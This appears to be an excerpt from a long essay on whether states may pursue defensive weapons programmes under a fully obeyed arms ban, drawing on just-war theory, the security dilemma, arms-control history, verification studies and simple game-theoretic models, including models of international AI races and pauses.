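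Dan Demetriou's *Defense with dignity* (2022) argues that self-defence is valuable for more than the security it brings, because people have a right to resist with dignity, which sometimes requires violence. Crummett and Swenson had already replied to an earlier version of this argument that fighting off an attacker may be no more dignified than never being attacked. By contrast, Chetan Cetty's *Self‐defense, claim‐rights, and guns* (2024) explains why it is wrong to interfere with somebody's self-defence without assuming a separate right of self-defence. If either McMahan or Cetty is right, a state can't insist on a particular weapon once it would be just as safe without it.

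### Where states differ from citizens

McMahan's third party disarms both people and then protects the one who was in danger. A treaty that everyone obeys disarms countries without protecting the vulnerable ones. No police force will come if a large country invades a small one with weapons that the treaty doesn't cover.

In *Private Guns and Public Safety* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Cetty argues that a handgun protects its owner only while threats are fairly rare, predictable and mild, and that keeping them so requires an effective state. Without one, each person's weapons give others a reason to arm. States are in this position, so they need a ban more than citizens do, because nothing else will stop them from arming against one another. But they also need to keep other means of defence. The gun ban that McMahan supports would leave people relying largely on the police, while a state that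 gives up one kind of weapon normally keeps its army.

The number of parties matters too. A government that bans guns knows very little about the millions of people affected. Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass 2020), and diplomats negotiating to remove them would know which of the nine had powerful enemies and small armies. Crummett and Swenson admit that their argument weakens when a government knows who will lose. For instance, they say it can't show that a tax on the rich is in the expected interest of the rich, because the government knows who they are. Similarly, nobody could tell a small state with powerful enemies that it would probably benefit from the ban, so a ban that leaves it less safe needs some other justification.

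That can easily happen even if everyone complies. In a variation on the example of the two rivals, one of them has a much smaller army. If neither builds the new weapon, the weaker state has a 12 per cent chance of suffering a devastating attack, because its rival can simply invade. If both build it, the chance is 10 per cent, because fear makes the rival more careful. The weaker state is in the position of the woman with the violent ex-husband. It wants the weapon because its rival has more tanks, and that threat remains even if the rival complies perfectly with the ban. Several of Russia's neighbours had a similar worry when they left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

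This is the best case for saying that a matching capability remains justified under full compliance, even though no rival would have one. Bass takes the self-defence argument for nuclear weapons more seriously than most of the other arguments he examines, but he sets strict limits on it. A state would have to face an enemy whose victory would be catastrophic, and it would have to have exhausted all reasonable conventional and diplomatic options. It couldn't use the weapons for blackmail or help other countries get them, and it would have to work towards giving them up quickly. He finds that most advocates of the argument don't meet these limits.

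The weaker state in the example probably couldn't justify the weapon either. It might find allies, as the weak do in Hobbes, or build fortifications and buy more anti-tank missiles. If any of these would make it nearly as safe as the banned weapon would, the weapon isn't necessary. The weapon must also be proportionate. The most important difference between states and the woman is that her gun mainly endangers her attacker, while a nuclear weapon or a contagious germ would kill huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the invasion. A gain of two percentage points in one country's safety is very small compared with those deaths.

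It also matters whether the state has already signed. Before it signs, it can refuse to join or ask for something in return. Hobbes holds that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear has to keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises. A danger the prince already knew about when he promised does not count. So a state that joined a ban knowing that its neighbour had a larger army can't later give that army as its reason for leaving. It might have a valid reason if the neighbour then doubled its army. This rule seems fair for a state that signed freely, though a modern reader may doubt that promises made under threat are binding at all.

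*Gun Rights*, a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, argues against McMahan that harmless gun owners have done nothing to make themselves liable to a ban, so the government may not force one on them even if everyone would be safer. Consent also answers this objection in the case of a treaty, because a state that joins has agreed to do without the weapon, whether or not it was liable to lose it.

DeGrazia's exemption could be adapted for states, and in one respect it would work better. The size of a neighbour's army is easier to check than an ex-husband's behaviour, so the parties to the ban wouldn't have to take a state's word for the danger it was in. But the exemption shouldn't let the weaker state keep the banned weapon, because its rival would want the same permission and people in other countries would still bear the risk of an accident. The parties would do better to protect the weaker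 state in other ways, such as by promising military help or limiting the number of troops near its border.

### Dangers outside the agreement

Even if every member of a ban obeys it, states that haven't joined aren't bound by it. Bass counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed it. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons altogether had the support of 122 states, but none of them had nuclear weapons, so their perfect compliance would leave the number of warheads in the world unchanged. Against a state outside a ban, every premise of the self-defence argument can still be true. The ban's members can respond to that state only with the weapons they are allowed to keep, or by getting it to join.

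Criminals and terrorists don't sign treaties, so they might seek a banned weapon even if every government complied. Universal compliance should make the weapon much harder to get, because there would be no state arsenals to steal from and no governments willing to supply it. A small group might still make a simple version of some weapons, such as nerve gas. But a government's stockpile of the same weapon would be little use against such a group, because the group may have no territory to retaliate against and retaliation would mostly kill its neighbours.

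Even if everyone obeyed a ban, accidents and nature could still endanger people. Once nobody has the weapon, nobody can fire it by mistake, but old shells may leak and a laboratory doing permitted research may let something escape. The first reader to comment on McMahan's post about guns described somebody living alone in country with bears and cougars, who might reasonably carry a gun even if all his fellow citizens obeyed the law. Hobbes made the underlying point when he wrote that people can't make covenants with beasts, because beasts don't understand what anyone is offering. Likewise, a ban on biological weapons wouldn't protect people from naturally occurring viruses.

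Protecting people from accidents and disease isn't self-defence in the sense this argument needs, because Premise 2 requires a threat of wrongful harm, and neither a bear nor a virus can wrong anyone. A government can still have an excellent reason to protect its people from these dangers, but that reason doesn't permit it to threaten anybody.

### Weapons, shields and samples when everyone complies

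The usual justification for building a matching weapon, that a rival has it or may get it, therefore no longer applies. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led Pakistan, said that if India got the bomb then Pakistan would too, "even if we have to feed on grass and leaves". If India had joined a ban and kept to it, that reason for a Pakistani bomb would never have applied. A state could still want the weapon for defence against a country outside the ban that has it, or against a rival with a much stronger army. But it would have to name that country or army, since the other parties to the ban would have no such weapons to cite.

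Protective measures would keep nearly all their justification, because accidents, disease and terrorism would still be possible. But the amount of protection should depend on the danger that remains. A country with no hostile neighbours outside the ban may not need a gas mask for every citizen, although it would want some for its emergency services.

At the 1986 Reykjavik summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, President Ronald Reagan defended a much larger protective measure, the missile shield he wanted to develop under the Strategic Defense Initiative. The two leaders were discussing the elimination of all ballistic missiles within ten years. According to the US State Department record, Reagan assumed that verification would show that neither side had any missiles left, but he still wanted a defence in case somebody later tried to build them again. Gorbachev answered that this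 would leave one side in doubt while the other kept weapons "under the guise of defensive weapons".

Reagan was right that if the missiles were gone, a shield that could only stop missiles would threaten nobody and would protect both countries against outsiders. He had offered to share it, though the Nuclear Museum notes that Gorbachev did not find the offer credible. But the shield did not exist yet, and the two countries would have had to give up their missiles while one of them was still testing it. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told an American official that this required "an exceptional level of trust", according to the National Security Archive. Full compliance would therefore justify a finished shield more easily than the ten years of work needed to build one.

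Threat research loses more of its justification than protective measures do, because the parties to the ban no longer need defences against one another. They may still want a few grams of a known nerve agent to test ambulance crews' masks, because a terrorist could make it or an old shell could release it. Doctors also need to study viruses that already make people ill.

Inventing a new weapon to study defences against it is hard to justify even without a ban, and harder still if everyone obeys one. A laboratory can no longer argue that a rival may be inventing the same thing. It may be the only place in the world where the weapon exists, and its own staff and visitors are then the people most likely to let it out. Only good evidence that an outsider or a criminal group was close to making the weapon could justify the work. Even then, chemists would first have to consider whether they could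 design the defence with a harmless substance that behaves similarly.

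## Why can defensive work look like a threat?

Other governments can see a new laboratory or a row of bunkers, but they have to guess what it is for. The same bunkers could belong to a country that wants to be left alone or to one preparing an attack. In the imagined ban that everyone obeyed, each party knew that the others were obeying it, but real governments don't know this. If they mistake a neighbour's defensive work for preparation to attack and arm in response, the defensive exemption (the part of a ban that says which defensive development remains allowed) could restart the arms race that the ban had stopped.

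### Fear without an aggressor

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), by the political scientist John Herz, gave this problem its name. Herz describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries about attack and seeks more power to protect itself, which makes the others feel less safe, so they do the same. The process has no natural end because nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely secure.

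The British historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that people at war see only the enemy's sins, but that historians often find later that each side was partly right and both had been caught in a terrible predicament. When two states have misread each other in this way, each can sincerely say it is answering a threat, so it is hard to call either liable.

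Butterfield called this mutual suspicion "Hobbesian fear" and saw no prospect of leaders overcoming it. Herz disagreed, according to Wheeler's *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008).

In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) divide the problem into two decisions. A government must first interpret what another state is doing and then choose whether to deter or reassure it. It risks creating hostility that neither side wanted if it is too suspicious, and leaving its country exposed to an aggressor if it is too trusting. The British government faced this choice in the mid-1930s, when it was unsure what the Nazis intended, and the suspicious interpretation was correct.

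Individuals can often protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a householder who puts bars on his windows alarms only burglars. States have fewer ways to do this. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid coasts and cut off colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but he overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that the British navy could seize.

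### Jervis's four situations

Robert Jervis asked when a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. He thought the answer depended mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell them apart.

One measure of whether attack or defence has the advantage is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If each side can offset the other's latest purchase by spending half as much, a first purchase of 100 tanks' worth of arms leads to replies worth 50, 25 and so on, and the total never reaches 200. If each reply has to be twice as big as the last purchase, the total has no limit. It also matters whether a country with a given set of forces does better by striking first or by waiting.

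The situation is worst when attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. States that only want to keep what they have must then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and in a crisis they have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 resembled this, because its leaders believed that attackers would win quickly and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. A defensive exemption would be almost useless in these conditions, since anything it permitted could serve an attack. The parties would have to ban the whole category, including work that some of them wanted for protection, or accept very close inspection.

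Jervis thinks that most periods of history are closer to a situation in which defence has the advantage but still looks like attack. Forts favour the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also advance. In that situation, the kind of weapon a state buys shows little about its plans, though the amount may show more. An exemption could therefore limit the number of weapons, allowing each party enough for defence but too few for conquest. But a state that wants more than its share may only be frightened, and Jervis warns that treating it as an aggressor can create a needless conflict.

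If attack has the advantage but looks different from defence, states can protect themselves without alarming others, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to build recognisable weapons. The parties to a ban could safely allow protective measures while forbidding all offensive weapons. But protection would be expensive and might fail, so each party would have to spot forbidden weapons early enough to respond, and might come to want some of its own.

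The safest situation is one where defence has the advantage and everyone can recognise it. A ban could then permit protective measures freely, and nobody would have much use for a matching capability. Jervis argues that the European powers could have been in this situation in the first decade of the twentieth century if they had understood their own technology. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, so in 1914 each army could have rushed to its own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

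The years before the war therefore illustrate both the best and the worst situations, depending on whether one looks at the weapons or at what leaders believed about them. An exemption that is technically safe may still fail if governments think it is unsafe.

Jervis also describes a case in which research into a threat causes the alarm. In the 1970s, missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they couldn't find the other side's submarines, so they were better suited to retaliation than to a first strike. An attacker would need anti-submarine weapons, and a peaceful state could therefore show its intentions by giving up research on them. But it might want that research to learn how vulnerable its own submarines were. Its rival would see the same experiments whether the aim was to protect submarines or to hunt them.

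### Two challenges to the theory

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that states' expected welfare follows a U-shaped curve as attack becomes easier. In their formal model, two identical states arm and decide whether to attack. Both do best when defence is very strong, because they can then keep the peace cheaply. As attack becomes easier, they have to spend more on arms to deter each other, and eventually war breaks out. If attack becomes easier still, their expected welfare rises again. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe therefore consider it only half right to think, as many scholars have since Jervis, that the world becomes more dangerous as attackers gain the advantage.

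An example shows how war could be better for a state than peace. Suppose each of two states has an income of 100 a year and must spend 40 on arms to deter the other, which leaves 60. If they fight, the winner no longer needs an army. It keeps its 100, gains 50 a year from the conquered land and pays 10 a year for the war, which leaves 140. The loser has nothing. With an even chance of winning, each state can expect 70 a year from war but only 60 from peace.

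Bressler and his colleagues find that wars also use fewer resources when attack is very strong. States put most of their resources into fighting when attackers and defenders have equal chances, because extra arms make the most difference then. If attackers nearly always win, a slightly bigger army matters less than moving first, and the war ends sooner. The state of Qin, for instance, ended more than two centuries of war between Chinese states by conquering the rest in nine years, helped by better organisation and siege technology.

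This result concerns the average prospects of two states before either knows which will lose, so it does little to justify attacking anyone. A self-defence justification can't count the loser's land as a benefit, and the people who would lose their country have not agreed to the gamble. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, because leaders have often expected quick victories and got long wars, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They would prefer states to unite by agreement. The model is more useful as a warning that a protective measure might lead to heavier arming and longer wars if it weakens an attacker's advantage without ending it.

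Sebastian Rosato thinks the state of technology matters much less than Jervis supposed. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, even a carefully written exemption will not keep rivals from suspecting each other. But great powers have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons, and their attempts show how much such agreements depend on telling attack from defence.

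### "Which end of it you are looking at"

In February 1932 delegates from about sixty countries met in Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference. One of the main proposals was to ban offensive weapons and allow defensive ones. President Franklin Roosevelt wrote in a 1933 message to the conference that if every nation gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defences would become impregnable and every frontier secure.

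The delegates could not agree which weapons were offensive. Jervis quotes the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." A committee of military experts suggested that a weapon was useful only for defending a state's own territory if it could not move under its own power, or could do so only after a long delay. Forts cannot move, so they should have been the clearest case, but in 1932 the Germans claimed that French forts were offensive because forts near a frontier can shelter an army that is about to cross it. The Germans also disputed the French view that armies of citizens serving short terms were naturally defensive.

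The French foreign minister concluded that one can judge weapons only by their owner's intentions. He was partly right, since nobody in France worried about British tanks. But a treaty can't rely on intentions, because governments hide them and later governments may change them. If states knew each other's intentions, they would hardly need a ban. Where offensive and defensive weapons do look different, a state's choice between them is some of the best evidence others can get of its intentions.

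Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to the sceptics that even without a fine line, practical people could see that some things were well to one side of it. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker, but they never banned them. The definitions were only part of the trouble. Germany was also demanding equality with the other powers, and Hitler withdrew from the conference in October 1933. The conference faded out the following year.

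Even heavy tanks can defend a country. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quotes, thought that a well-placed reserve of French tanks could have turned the German breakthrough of 1940 into a disaster for the Germans. Jervis replies that France would have needed tanks for this only because Germany had them, whereas Germany needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had none.

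His reply suggests a good test for a mutual ban. The drafters can ask whether a defender would still want the weapon if no attacker had it. A fort passes this test, but a capability held only to answer the same weapon does not.

Defences can still help an aggressor. Winston Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that the French army could no longer enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies. The forts would make it safer for Germany to threaten its eastern neighbours. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel.

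### Shields that make a first strike safer

States have sometimes limited protective measures for this reason. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed in return not to fortify its Pacific islands. Fortified bases would have protected the Philippines, but they would also have helped an American fleet attack Japan.

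Missile defence is the best-known example. Reagan's shield would have threatened nobody if all the missiles had been eliminated, but when both sides keep their missiles, a shield too small to stop a full attack could still protect its owner from retaliation. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival launches them all, 900 get through. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys all but 120 of its rival's missiles, the shield can stop 100 of those and only 20 get through.

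Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other could retaliate. Jervis says this reverses common sense, because a weapon that protects a country's cities counts as offensive, while missiles aimed at the other side's cities count as defensive if they can only deter. Some arms controllers therefore opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would preserve the ability to retaliate.

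The United States and the Soviet Union put this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It essentially banned defences that would have threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, according to Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024), and aimed to prevent an arms race that might tempt either country to attack in a crisis. Each country could still have two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

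President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. His administration said the country needed protection from limited attacks by "rogue states", above all Iran and North Korea. According to Booth and Wheeler, critics at home and abroad replied that the United States could one day combine missile defences with its own nuclear missiles in a disarming strike. Both claims could be true, since interceptors that stop a North Korean missile might also stop the few Russian missiles left after such a strike.

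The withdrawal did not start an immediate arms race. Weeks before it took effect, the United States and Russia had signed a treaty cutting their deployed warheads. By 2017 the Americans had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a large Russian attack. But Russia worried about what the system might become. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, as an answer to American missile defences. Russia might have wanted some of these weapons anyway, so it is hard to know how much the American defences contributed to their development.

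American plans have since become much larger. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome, to stop attacks by major powers as well as small ones. It would include interceptors in orbit. China and Russia objected jointly that May, saying that the project ignored the connection between offensive and defensive strategic weapons. In July Congress approved about $25 billion towards it. A few dozen interceptors could plausibly be meant for North Korea, but a shield designed to stop Russian and Chinese missiles is much harder to see as harmless, whatever its builders intend.

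Whether a protective measure is harmless depends on what else its owner has, so a defensive exemption can't rest merely on the fact that the measure kills nobody. A vaccine poses no threat in a country without germ weapons, but a country that had them could release a disease more safely once it had vaccinated its own army. This is one reason biological defence programmes attract suspicion.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian cousin

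Many dangerous technologies also have peaceful uses, which creates a separate problem for a ban. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why some technologies are harder to control by treaty than others, using two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell a permitted activity from a forbidden one, which they apply to civilian and military use. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

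Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so the parties need closer inspections. High integration makes those inspections riskier, because someone who visits a drone factory to look for one forbidden model may learn about many other drones. A technology with both properties therefore creates a severe trade-off between transparency and security.

Vaynman and Volpe rated distinguishability as high or low based on whether the military and civilian versions differ physically, in how they are developed, or in how they are deployed, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. If these factors conflicted, they judged which mattered most. They rated military and civilian integration separately, based on the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but hardly any civilian ones besides setting off avalanches.

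Vaynman and Volpe's data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons. Five moved from one group to another over time, so there are 29 episodes. The data leave out components and general tools such as semiconductors and railways. Most of these would have been hard to distinguish and widely used, but states had little reason to limit them anyway, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

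| Group | Technologies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use (the "permissive zone") | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology, 1957–1970 | Agreements, some of them without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow military use | Chemical and nuclear technology; biological technology to 1953; rockets to 1970; firearms to 1840; hypersonic vehicles | Intrusive inspections for chemical and nuclear technology; a narrow agreement on early biological weapons; none for the rest |
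| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Air defence, aeroplanes, helicopters, airships, armoured vehicles, artillery, conventional explosives, cruise missiles, drones to 2006, firearms from 1840, lasers, machine guns, ships, railcars, submarines, torpedoes | Agreements that relied on intelligence or limited inspections, or that victors imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use (the "dead zone") | Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970, biological technology from 1953 | No agreements except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol |

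A technology can become easier to control, as rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for their space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become bigger and still took off from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened underground silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

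In space, weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no provisions for verifying its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because American officials thought they could recognise a Soviet weapon themselves. Later spacecraft could meet and dock with other satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. A 1984 report to Congress said that the necessary inspections might reveal sensitive information about other American systems.

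Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps to explain why so many states have accepted inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in the other five. These results may slightly overstate how well the theory fits. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, though states probably had little reason to want one, as with semiconductors. They also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings, with narrow military and wide civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals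 in a group with better prospects. Chemical weapons, unlike biological ones, are covered by a treaty with inspections, so the outcomes may have influenced how they sorted the two technologies.

They expect military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI only by its hidden code, and to be so widely used that no government will want to reveal how it works. They suggest limiting how states use such a technology instead of whether they possess it, because others can observe its use. But others would then discover a violation only after the damage is done, which is a serious weakness if the technology is dangerous before anyone uses it.

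### What a defensive exemption has to make visible

A defensive exemption also requires telling defensive work from offensive work, which this study does not measure. Knowing that a tank is military and a tractor is civilian doesn't show whether the tank's owner means to attack. Air defence is in one of the groups whose military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish, since civilians don't use anti-aircraft missiles, but Egypt used such missiles to support an invasion. A high rating therefore doesn't prove that outsiders could tell defensive work from offensive work. A low rating suggests extra difficulty, because inspectors may have to distinguish civilian, defensive and offensive work. For example, a freezer of dangerous germs could belong to a hospital laboratory, a vaccine programme or a weapons programme.

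The four attributes can still help distinguish defence from attack. A gas mask doesn't look like a gas shell. Its makers use different equipment, soldiers carry it differently, and nobody can convert one into the other. But chemists test the mask with nerve agent, and only the quantity, where they keep it and the absence of shells to put it in show that the agent is for defence. Even those differences disappear when a government develops a matching capability to deter an attack, because it must have the weapon ready to fire.

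Rules can create some differences between defensive and offensive work that don't exist naturally. The parties could permit nerve agent only in small amounts at a few declared laboratories, so that a large batch, or any batch elsewhere, would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. Missile silos had a similar effect by helping each superpower's intelligence analysts assess the other side, although neither superpower built them for that purpose. Such rules work less well for a germ, because a few grams can grow into a large stock, and they don't address knowledge that a laboratory has already acquired.

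## How much risk of cheating would justify defensive development?

Even a small risk of cheating can justify making gas masks, but only a much larger one could justify building a weapon. How large the risk must be depends partly on why the rival might cheat. Some governments would break a ban only because they feared that other countries were breaking it, while others would break it to be the only country with the weapon.

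### Fear and temptation

Game theorists model the frightened governments as players in an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of Rousseau's that Jervis uses to explain the security dilemma. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They would all rather have stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will chase a rabbit himself.

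Suppose two states have signed a ban, and each scores the possible outcomes for itself as follows:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

If a state is sure its rival will restrain, it does better to restrain too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If it is sure the rival is cheating, it does better to build, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. Usually it is sure of neither. If x is the chance that the rival restrains, the average payoff is 4x for restraint and 3x + 2(1 − x), or x + 2, for building. Restraint is better only if x is above two thirds, so either state will build if it thinks the chance of cheating is more than one in three, even though neither wants to be the only one with the weapon. This is why Hobbes made disarming conditional on others doing the same.

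If the value of building alone rises from 3 to 5, building is worth 3x + 2. That is more than 4x whatever x is, so the state builds even if it trusts its rival completely. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if neither built, but each gains by building whatever the other does.

The difference matters for self-defence. In the assurance game, a state builds to avoid a payoff of 0, which it gets if it is defenceless against a rival that cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would build even against a rival it knew to be honest, and which had therefore threatened nobody, to get 5 instead of 4. Its government may also sincerely fear cheating, but it would build without that fear.

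Writers who favour a ban on superintelligence usually think the great powers are in an assurance game, because a race would be dangerous even for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each side a payoff of 5 if neither races and 3 for racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 if both build and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint is better if the chance that the rival also restrains itself is above one in nine.

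These scores are judgements about how leaders should see the matter, and a leader who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins overall will score it differently. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, rivals that are almost level are the most likely to race, because cutting a few corners could put either of them ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that share the risk of a disaster. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can sustain mutual restraint but not unrestrained racing. At intermediate risk, they can sustain either, so whether they race depends on what each expects the other to do.

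Governments sometimes overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

### A test for defensive programmes

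Suppose a state doesn't fully trust the other parties to a ban and is considering a defensive programme. Let p be the chance that a rival will cheat without the programme, and H the harm that would follow. The programme would prevent a share r of that harm. It would also alarm the rival, raising the chance of cheating by q, and its own accidents would cause an expected harm of c.

Without the programme, the expected harm is p·H. With it, the rival cheats with probability p + q, the share 1 − r of the harm still gets through, and the accidents add c. The programme therefore lowers the expected harm only if

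p·r·H > q·(1 − r)·H + c

The left side is how much defensive development reduces the harm from cheating that would have happened anyway. The right side is the harm it adds by provoking more cheating and causing accidents.

Suppose cheating would kill 100,000 people (H = 100, counting in thousands). The programme would halve the deaths (r = 0.5), make cheating five percentage points more likely (q = 0.05) and kill 1,000 people in accidents on average (c = 1). The left side is then 50p and the right side is 2.5 + 1, or 3.5. So the programme reduces harm only if the chance of cheating, p, is above 7 per cent.

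The threshold varies greatly with the kind of work. The invented figures below show how the three forms of defensive development might compare when H is 100.

| Programme | r | q | c | Chance of cheating needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas masks | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| A matching weapon | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 | 14% |
| Inventing a new agent to study defences against it | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 | 35% |

Gas masks pass the test against almost any rival, as long as the masks don't frighten it. If they made the rival even one percentage point more likely to cheat, the threshold for masks would rise sixfold, to 1.2 per cent. Research into a new agent has the highest threshold because it prevents the least harm and its accidents are the worst.

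The hardest figure to estimate, after p, is q. In the first game above, a rival that was 90 per cent sure of the state's restraint would continue to hold back if a new laboratory reduced its confidence to 80 per cent, but a rival whose confidence fell from 70 to 60 per cent would start building. The same laboratory could therefore be harmless between countries that trust each other but disastrous between countries that don't, which are also the countries that most want to build it.

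No intelligence agency can measure the chance of cheating to within a few percentage points. The chance isn't negligible, since the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, but a government that wants a programme can always say 10 per cent where a sceptic would say 5. The test is more useful for showing what a government has to believe to justify its programme. A minister who supports the matching weapon in the table must think the chance of cheating is above 14 per cent, and others can ask for the evidence.

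### Deaths that don't cancel out

If the chance of cheating is 10 per cent, the programme with the 7 per cent threshold would on average prevent 5,000 deaths and cause 3,500. Preventing more deaths than it causes is not enough to justify the programme, because this comparison gives every death the same weight, regardless of who dies or who is responsible.

The 1,000 people killed in accidents would be bystanders, so the stricter limit of wide proportionality applies to them. If each accidental death counted as much as five deaths prevented, the right side of the test would be 2.5 + 5 and the threshold would more than double, to 15 per cent. The programme would fail at a 10 per cent chance of cheating, even though it would save lives on balance. Philosophers have not agreed on any such multiplier, but some extra weight seems right.

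The rival's own people are probably bystanders too. If the chance of cheating is 10 per cent, their government is nine times as likely to be obeying the ban as breaking it.

The test also compares the programme only with doing nothing, but the necessity condition requires comparing it with every less harmful option. With a 10 per cent chance of cheating, expected deaths are 10,000 without the programme and 8,500 with it. Inspections that cut the chance of cheating to 4 per cent would reduce expected deaths to 4,000 on their own. Adding the programme to the inspections would raise expected deaths to 5,500, so it would do more harm than good even though it looked worthwhile compared with doing nothing.

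### Catching a third of the cheats

Inspectors can have this effect without catching every cheat. In an assurance game, they only have to keep each side's confidence above its threshold. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, they can change the rival's choice, because cheating is less attractive if the other side may find out in time to respond.

Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the main example, each country scores 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheating country scores 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent.

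A required detection rate of 32 per cent is surprisingly low, but it depends on the scores, which Gan chose for illustration. If an unanswered advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, inspectors would have to catch 83 per cent of cheats. A 32 per cent rate would also deter only a government that weighs the odds as the model does, and one that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

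Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. Two independent methods that each catch 20 per cent of cheats will together catch 36 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests for this reason that methods with individual gaps could together form an effective system. But the second method adds nothing if the same trick evades both.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival can react, and the harder it is for both firms to keep holding back.

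### Breakout and hedging

Whether a state can safely wait depends on the breakout time, the time a rival would need to get from permitted activity to the banned weapon. Suppose a rival would need twelve months, inspectors would probably notice after three, and the state could then build its own weapon or an adequate defence in six. The state would be ready three months before the rival, so it would not need to build anything in advance. If the rival needed only six months, the state would be ready three months after it.

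Battleships had one of the longest breakout times of any weapon. They took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is why the great powers could limit large warships between the world wars without inspections. The same powers never managed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers.

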